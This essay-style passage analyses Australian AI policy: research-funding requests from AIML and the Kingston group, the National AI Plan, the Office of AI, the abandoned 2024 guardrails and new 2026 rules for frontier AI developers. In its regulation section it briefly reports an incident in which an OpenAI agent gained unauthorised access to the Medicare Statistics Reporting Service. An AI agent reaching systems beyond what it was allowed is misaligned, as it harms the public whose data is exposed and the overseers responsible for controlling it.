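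Two of the Kingston essay's contributors were blunter in comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025). Sue Keay called the Plan "a recipe that forgets the actual cooking". She was frustrated that the government was only now assessing the country's computing, when other countries had been building theirs quickly since at least 2018. Toby Walsh compared the Plan with about $48 billion of AI investment promised in Britain in a single month. That comparison is unfair as it stands, because the British figure includes private money, and the Plan lists private proposals for Australian data centres that could exceed $100 billion. Walsh's case is stronger on public money. Britain had just announced a $1 billion fund for AI start-ups and $500 million for computing, and Australia would need about $600 million to match the two together, adjusted for population.

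AIML's deputy director, Melissa McCradden, commented in the same collection, but on safety and the use of existing laws, not on money for research.

### An Office of AI and the American companies

Progress in early 2026 consisted mostly of written government replies. In February the Australian Government (2026) answered an inquiry into sovereign capability in the technology sector by pointing to the National AI Plan and to a 2024 law that guides large public investments in the national interest. On 1 April the Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee on adopting AI, which had reported in November 2024.

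In May, the Australian Financial Review (2026) reported that Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, was leading a push to get companies and government departments to choose local AI products. This was the nearest thing to Lucey's purchasing rule, but it relied on persuasion and set no fixed share. Keay had told INTHEBLACK, an accountants' magazine, that the Plan lacked incentives for Australian organisations to buy local AI or create their own.

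In July Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced an Office of AI and a set of national AI standards. The New Daily (2026) quoted him warning against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". *From patchwork to playbook*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, says the office sits in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the standards will be mandatory, with legislation expected early in 2027. An office close to the prime minister can make departments work together, but creating one does not fund research. The Australian Academy of Science called the office a welcome first step and asked for investment in research, computing and skills. ATSE made much the same point in *New AI Office only the first step* (2026). On 1 September, in its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), it asked for sovereign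 AI to become a national priority.

That month the government opened a consultation on large data centres and AI training. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) describes sovereign AI capability as developing AI in Australia, partnering with the companies that build frontier models, and adopting AI across the economy. This is much broader than ATSE's definition, and it includes adopting AI, which Lucey and van den Hengel had contrasted with creating it. Under the proposals, large data centres would have to support the shift to clean energy, save water, consult local communities and impose no net costs on them.

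At a parliamentary hearing on 18 September, officials explained what they wanted from the American companies, as reported in Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyberintelligence agency, said the agency already had the most advanced models but relied entirely on a digital connection to the United States, and she wanted models hosted in Australia. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, said the armed forces could not depend on overseas technology that someone could "have a bad day and turn off".

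Their worry is reasonable, but training models in Australia is not the obvious way to address it. To keep working when the cable is cut, an agency needs a copy of the finished model running on Australian machines, wherever the company trained it. The better argument for local training is that it would give the government bargaining power. A company that has spent billions on an Australian data centre has something to lose, so the government could demand early access to its new models. But Australian copyright law prevents the companies from training in the country on Australian content. In September the government was considering a change that many writers and artists opposed.

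Officials also hoped that training AI models in Australia would bring talented Australians home. They cited the AI Safety Institute, which had already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley. It did so before any frontier company had trained a model in Australia, so the example supports funding Australian institutions at least as well as it supports local model training.

Local technology companies and AI experts objected in October, at the Senate hearing that Hendry reported. They wanted the government to build domestic capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training in Australia. They also called for local buying, which suggests that Lucey's rule was not in place. By 13 October a parliamentary inquiry had sent the government its recommendations, and *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported a complaint about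 political interference. Walsh appeared before Parliament's joint AI committee on 21 October. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) described an argument over whether the committee's members had been too gentle with American AI executives.

Neither Lucey nor van den Hengel is known to have commented publicly on the National AI Plan, the Office of AI or the data-centre consultation, or to have given evidence to Parliament in 2026. The public record of the hearings is long and press coverage is patchy, so one of them may have spoken without attracting notice.

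### What they got

| Request | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion for AI research and development | No equivalent programme; the Plan counts $460 million of existing funding |
| A network of university centres | None announced in the Plan's measures on capability; one funding round for partnerships with business |
| Budgets for five to ten years | No general commitment |
| Support for start-ups | Partly met, through the National Reconstruction Fund |
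| National datasets | Under way, at the stage of pilots and exploration |
| A set share of AI bought in Australia | No known rule; a campaign to encourage local buying |
| Joint university and company posts | No known federal scheme |
| A sovereign language model | Under consideration in the Plan; officials now favour American models trained locally |

Even where the government did something similar to what they asked, there is no known evidence that it did so because of AIML, Lucey, van den Hengel or the Kingston group. ATSE, the Academy of Science and the technology industry were making many of the same requests.

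University researchers may still get long-term funding from another source. One condition proposed in the September consultation is that companies training AI in Australia invest in local capability, skills, research and innovation. If the government adopts it and requires a substantial investment, OpenAI or Anthropic could pay for the kind of research centre that the Kingston group wanted funded from the federal budget.

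## How did they speak of risk and regulation?

Lucey and van den Hengel said little in public about how Australia should regulate AI. In a collection on responsible AI, they wrote about research, robots and business. Two of their colleagues at AIML said more about the harm AI can do and asked for rules to prevent it. Meanwhile, the federal government proposed legal duties for anyone using AI in high-risk settings, dropped the proposal, and in November 2026 announced different duties for the largest developers.

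### The 2023 consultation

The government opened its consultation on safe and responsible AI on 1 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Ed Husic, in *Safe and responsible AI*, his statement as industry and science minister, called the task "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". The discussion paper put 20 questions to the public, which a law firm reproduced in Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023). The main ones were:

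- Which risks do existing laws fail to cover?
- Should Australia ban any uses of AI, and what would a ban do to its technology industry?
- Should the rules be stricter where the risk is higher?
- Should they be voluntary or compulsory, and should they apply to those who develop AI, those who deploy it, or both?
- What could the government do apart from regulating?

The last question was an obvious opportunity for AIML, because research funding is a way to influence AI without passing a law. The government extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Responsible AI in Australia* (2023).

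No text of a submission from AIML, the University of Adelaide, Lucey or van den Hengel has been found, though one may still exist, since the department kept confidential responses private. The lack of a text is therefore not evidence that they opposed regulation or had no interest in it. ATSE, their partner in the essay collection, made its *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI Practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023) in its own name, so it can't be taken as a statement of AIML's views.

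### What "responsible AI" meant in the essays

The November 2023 collection is better evidence of what the two men thought. Most contributors to the volume, which ATSE published with AIML, gave their own definition of responsible AI. Jon Whittle, who ran CSIRO's data science arm, defined it as developing and using AI so that it benefits people while keeping the risk of harm low. He divided the risks into three kinds. Some come from using a system, such as a chatbot that invents academic citations. Others come from careless development, such as never checking training data for bias. The hardest to manage are the effects on society, such as the environmental impact of running a chatbot for millions of people.

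Lucey's definition was about timing. He wrote that AI had gone from a laboratory curiosity to something governments and companies could deploy, and was now mature enough for people to ask how it was affecting society and how to use it responsibly. He then moved straight to the advantage for Australia, which he said could share in new opportunities "if we can get ahead of the rest of the world". He didn't name a particular harm or propose a rule. In the essay that follows, most of the discussion of risk is about Australian companies taking too little of it.

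The Kingston AI Group used the word in a similar way. Although the subtitle of its essay is about what Australia's responsible AI future should look like, the group uses "de-risking" AI to mean making the technology a safer investment. There is little in either essay about harms such as a wrong diagnosis.

Van den Hengel thought the public still imagined AI as sentient robots, when most of it was software that analyses information and makes predictions, or "math and computer code". This was a fair point, but the robots he had in mind were loyal household helpers, and he used the gap between them and what existed to argue for more robotics research. He wasn't addressing people who thought AI dangerous, and his point wouldn't reassure them, because software can do serious damage without a body.

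Lana Tikhomirov, a doctoral student, made the clearest call for law by anyone at AIML, writing with Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide. They argued that a hospital is a system of people and machines, and that AI often fails because its developers don't understand the people. A doctor may follow a computer's advice when it conflicts with good clinical practice, or ignore advice that would have helped. Some algorithms for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed a large share of cases because they didn't account for which patients they were used on. They asked for legal frameworks to protect Australians from badly made AI and from AI used in the wrong place.

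Another contributor, Ian Oppermann, the New South Wales government's chief data scientist, wanted governments to test existing laws before writing new ones. He wanted any new laws to be based on preventing harm, because a law about a particular technology soon goes out of date. Andrew Dettmer, a union president who also contributed, wanted workers to have the right to refuse the collection of their data.

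None of this appeared in the main recommendations. In their joint summary, ATSE and AIML recommended investing in research and its links with industry, building science and technology skills, and teaching the public about AI. Elsewhere in the summary, they wrote that regulation needs to consider "data inputs, fail-safe mechanisms and verifiable security" if the public is to accept AI in daily life. In practice, that would mean checking where the training data came from, what a system does when something goes wrong, and whether an outsider can confirm that it is secure. These are sensible things to regulate, but they didn't say whether the checks should be compulsory or who should carry them out.

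Several groups that answered the government's consultation had very different priorities. The advocacy group GAP worried in *Safe and Responsible AI* that the government might be disregarding catastrophic and existential risks "in pursuit of economic benefit". The Gradient Institute objected that the proposed approach ignored new dangers to public safety from the most capable models. In *Submission*, written for the Australia Institute think tank, Jordan Guiao asked the government to make companies such as OpenAI and Google reveal what data they train on and where they get it.

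Some of the difference arose because these groups were answering questions about governance, while the essayists could choose their topics. But they also disagreed, since GAP saw enthusiasm for AI's economic benefits as part of the danger, while Lucey saw responsible AI as a market that Australia should enter early.

### The expert group and the guardrails

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, reported that almost everyone who made a submission wanted the government to act on the harms of AI, and that there was broad agreement that voluntary promises from companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, perhaps an AI Act like the European Union's.

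The government accepted that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm. It said it would consider mandatory guardrails for those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, where the damage can be hard or impossible to undo. Low-risk uses, such as automating a company's internal paperwork, would stay largely free of new rules. In the meantime, it promised a voluntary safety standard and a temporary expert group to help develop the options.

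This became the AI Expert Group, which Lucey joined in February 2024. The group's work contributed to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, which Husic released that September. The paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI and ten duties. Organisations would have had to manage risks, look after their data, test their systems before and after release, and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved and give them a way to challenge the result.

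The government offered three ways to put the duties into law:

1. **Use existing laws:** add the duties to the rules for each industry as needed.
2. **Pass a framework law:** use one new law to adapt existing rules across the economy.
3. **Pass an AI Act:** create a separate law on AI that covers the whole economy.

The first would have disrupted regulators least, but could have left people better protected in some industries than in others. The third would have given everyone the same duties, but these might have overlapped with existing rules, such as those for medical devices.

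Lucey's membership shows that he was willing to help the government design guardrails. He made no known comment on them, so it is unclear whether he supported all ten, which legal route he preferred, or whether he thought they should be compulsory. He did speak about the role of governments in AI at a public lecture in Adelaide that October.

Two other members did comment. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney was "really pleased" with the paper, as quoted in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*, published by ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales also welcomed the guardrails, but he told the Science Media Centre that "the biggest risk is that Australia misses out on the opportunity". He said that Australia was investing less than Canada in the basic science, and he worried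 about how long the rules would take. AIML's leaders, who belong to the Kingston group with Walsh, had been saying similar things about investment, but he was giving his own opinion.

### McCradden's case for a floor

Melissa McCradden, now AIML's deputy director, spoke about the guardrails much more directly. In September 2024, when she was a clinical research fellow at the institute and AI director of a women's and children's health service, she told the Science Media Centre that the government's job was "setting the floor". She meant minimum standards that protect people's rights, keep processes fair and exclude nobody.

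She argued that no AI tool is perfect, so people need protection when a chatbot gives bad advice or an algorithm makes the wrong decision. Those responsible for a system should know when it works well and when it doesn't. There should be a back-up for when it fails, and people who have concerns or are poorly represented by the system should have another way to get essential services. She wanted consumers and Aboriginal knowledge holders to help set the standards.

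McCradden didn't give an example from a hospital, but it is easy to see how her principles would apply to one. Suppose a children's hospital buys a sepsis alarm that its developer trained mostly on adults:

- **Knowing the limits:** the hospital would test the alarm on its own patients and warn staff if it was unreliable for newborns.
- **A back-up:** a nurse who thought a baby was ill could call a doctor even if the alarm stayed silent.
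- **A choice:** parents who didn't trust the system could still get proper care for their child without it.

For any of this to work, Australia would need people who can test the alarm and a rule requiring the hospital to have them test it, even if the alarm was built elsewhere.

Semmler also welcomed the guardrails, but pointed out that some risks appear only when people start using a system, and researchers have little evidence about them. An alarm might do well in testing and still cause deaths if busy staff relied on it too much. Shaanan Cohney of the University of Melbourne was more critical. He called the proposals very high-level and feared that companies would hire auditors to tick boxes when the public needed detailed rules for each industry. He had a point, since "test your system" means very different things for a sepsis alarm and a program that sorts job applications. But a general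 duty can exist alongside a detailed medical standard, and McCradden never suggested that the floor should be the only protection.

### What happened to the guardrails

The government never wrote the ten duties into law, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* notes that the government abandoned the guardrails as the Trump presidency began. The timing suggests American pressure but doesn't prove it. There had also been a change at home, as Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, stopped being minister in May 2025.

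ADM+S complains that the government seems to expect courts, agencies and businesses to work out for themselves how old laws apply to new technology. A family harmed by a faulty sepsis alarm could still go to court, but only after the harm was done. The government had identified this weakness in January 2024.

The Albanese government returned to compulsory rules in another form in November 2026. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that it would create a regulator for frontier AI companies, with power to enforce significant penalties. Lexie White wrote in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the cause was an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Albanese also accepted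 all 18 recommendations of a review of how Australia handles such breaches. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour by their models, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers or users intended.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Safeguards announced in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Anyone developing or deploying AI in high-risk settings | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
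| Main duties | Testing, human oversight, telling people about AI, letting them challenge results | Independent evaluation, security controls, rapid reporting of incidents |
| Typical case | A hospital using a sepsis alarm | OpenAI releasing a new model |
| Status in late 2026 | Dropped | Legislation promised |

The new safeguards are closer to what the Gradient Institute and GAP were worried about in 2023 than to what McCradden supported in 2024. They should make it harder for a company to release a dangerous model or hide a break-in. As announced, they would do nothing about a hospital that uses a poor sepsis alarm from a small supplier.

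### Do investment and regulation support each other?

Advocates of more funding for Australian AI often say that it would also help the government regulate the technology. Kylie Walker, ATSE's chief executive, told the Science Media Centre in September 2024 that local AI industries would give the government "greater ability to regulate AI development" in line with the community's values. AIML came close to saying the same when, with ATSE, it described Australia as well placed to lead in both technical and regulatory innovation.

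The claim is most convincing when it is about expertise. The 2026 safeguards require independent evaluation of frontier models, which needs people who know how to do it. Research can also expand what regulators can require. In his essay for the ATSE collection, Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, imagined a self-driving car whose positioning system suddenly places it on the other side of the city. A car that could detect the error would stop safely, while today's might drive into pedestrians. He wrote that researchers had given this problem little attention compared with raising scores on standard tests. A regulator can't reasonably require such a feature until somebody has made it work, so funding the research would help make a stricter law possible.

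But experts are useful to a regulator only if they are independent. Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology declared a grant from OpenAI when he commented on the guardrails, and AIML takes money from the Commonwealth Bank, which uses AI and would want a say in any rules about it. Declaring an interest is right, but a small country may struggle to find enough specialists without one. This is a good reason for the government to pay for evaluators itself.

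Walker's claim about local industry is weaker. The government can inspect and fine a company in Adelaide more easily than one in San Francisco, but the models it is most worried about come from San Francisco, and they would still come from there if Adelaide had more AI companies.

Regulation may also help the AI industry by making people more willing to use its products. The UTS Human Technology Institute's *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper* supported this view in 2023. Nicole Gillespie of the University of Queensland found that 70 per cent of Australians thought AI needed regulation and only a third thought existing safeguards were enough. Her colleague Steve Lockey said that believing safeguards were adequate predicted trust better than anything else they measured, including the benefits people expected from AI. Their evidence comes from surveys, and what people say about trust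 is an imperfect guide to what they will use.

Even if safeguards brought in many new users, most would probably choose American products. Public trust helps a country adopt AI, but Lucey and van den Hengel wanted Australia to create it.

Lucey's hope of profiting from responsible AI depends on regulation more than his essay suggests. Thorough testing is expensive, and a company can recover the cost only if its customers have to buy a tested product or can tell that it is better. A law creates such customers. Australian companies could look for them in Europe, where the law is stricter, and Alex Jenkins of Curtin University thought even voluntary Australian guidelines would help businesses prepare for markets like that. But starting with customers at home would be easier.

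Investment and regulation conflict over costs, because a start-up with ten employees can't absorb the cost of compliance as easily as Google can. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University thought the first guardrail, on accountability and compliance, would put off small and medium-sized businesses, the companies Lucey most wanted to support. The Kingston group also thought health data could make Australia a leader in medical AI, but medicine is one of the areas where strict rules are hardest to avoid.

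The government could reduce this conflict by paying for shared testing facilities. It could also set up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new product on a small scale, under supervision and with looser rules. Some submitters asked for one in 2023, according to the Australian Government. Either would help small companies without lowering the standard for their finished products.

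Competition for staff is harder to avoid, because a researcher who joins the regulator is no longer available to a university or a start-up. Training more researchers would help, but it would take years, and the government wants its regulator sooner.

Another danger is that spending will replace regulation. In 2023 Husic counted $41 million towards the responsible development of AI, but the money was for the National AI Centre and a programme to help small businesses adopt the technology. AIML's $20 million Responsible AI Research Centre began in December 2024, and within a year the government had abandoned the guardrails. Nothing suggests that the centre's creation led to that decision. The centre's research may well make AI safer, but it doesn't require a hospital to test its sepsis alarm.
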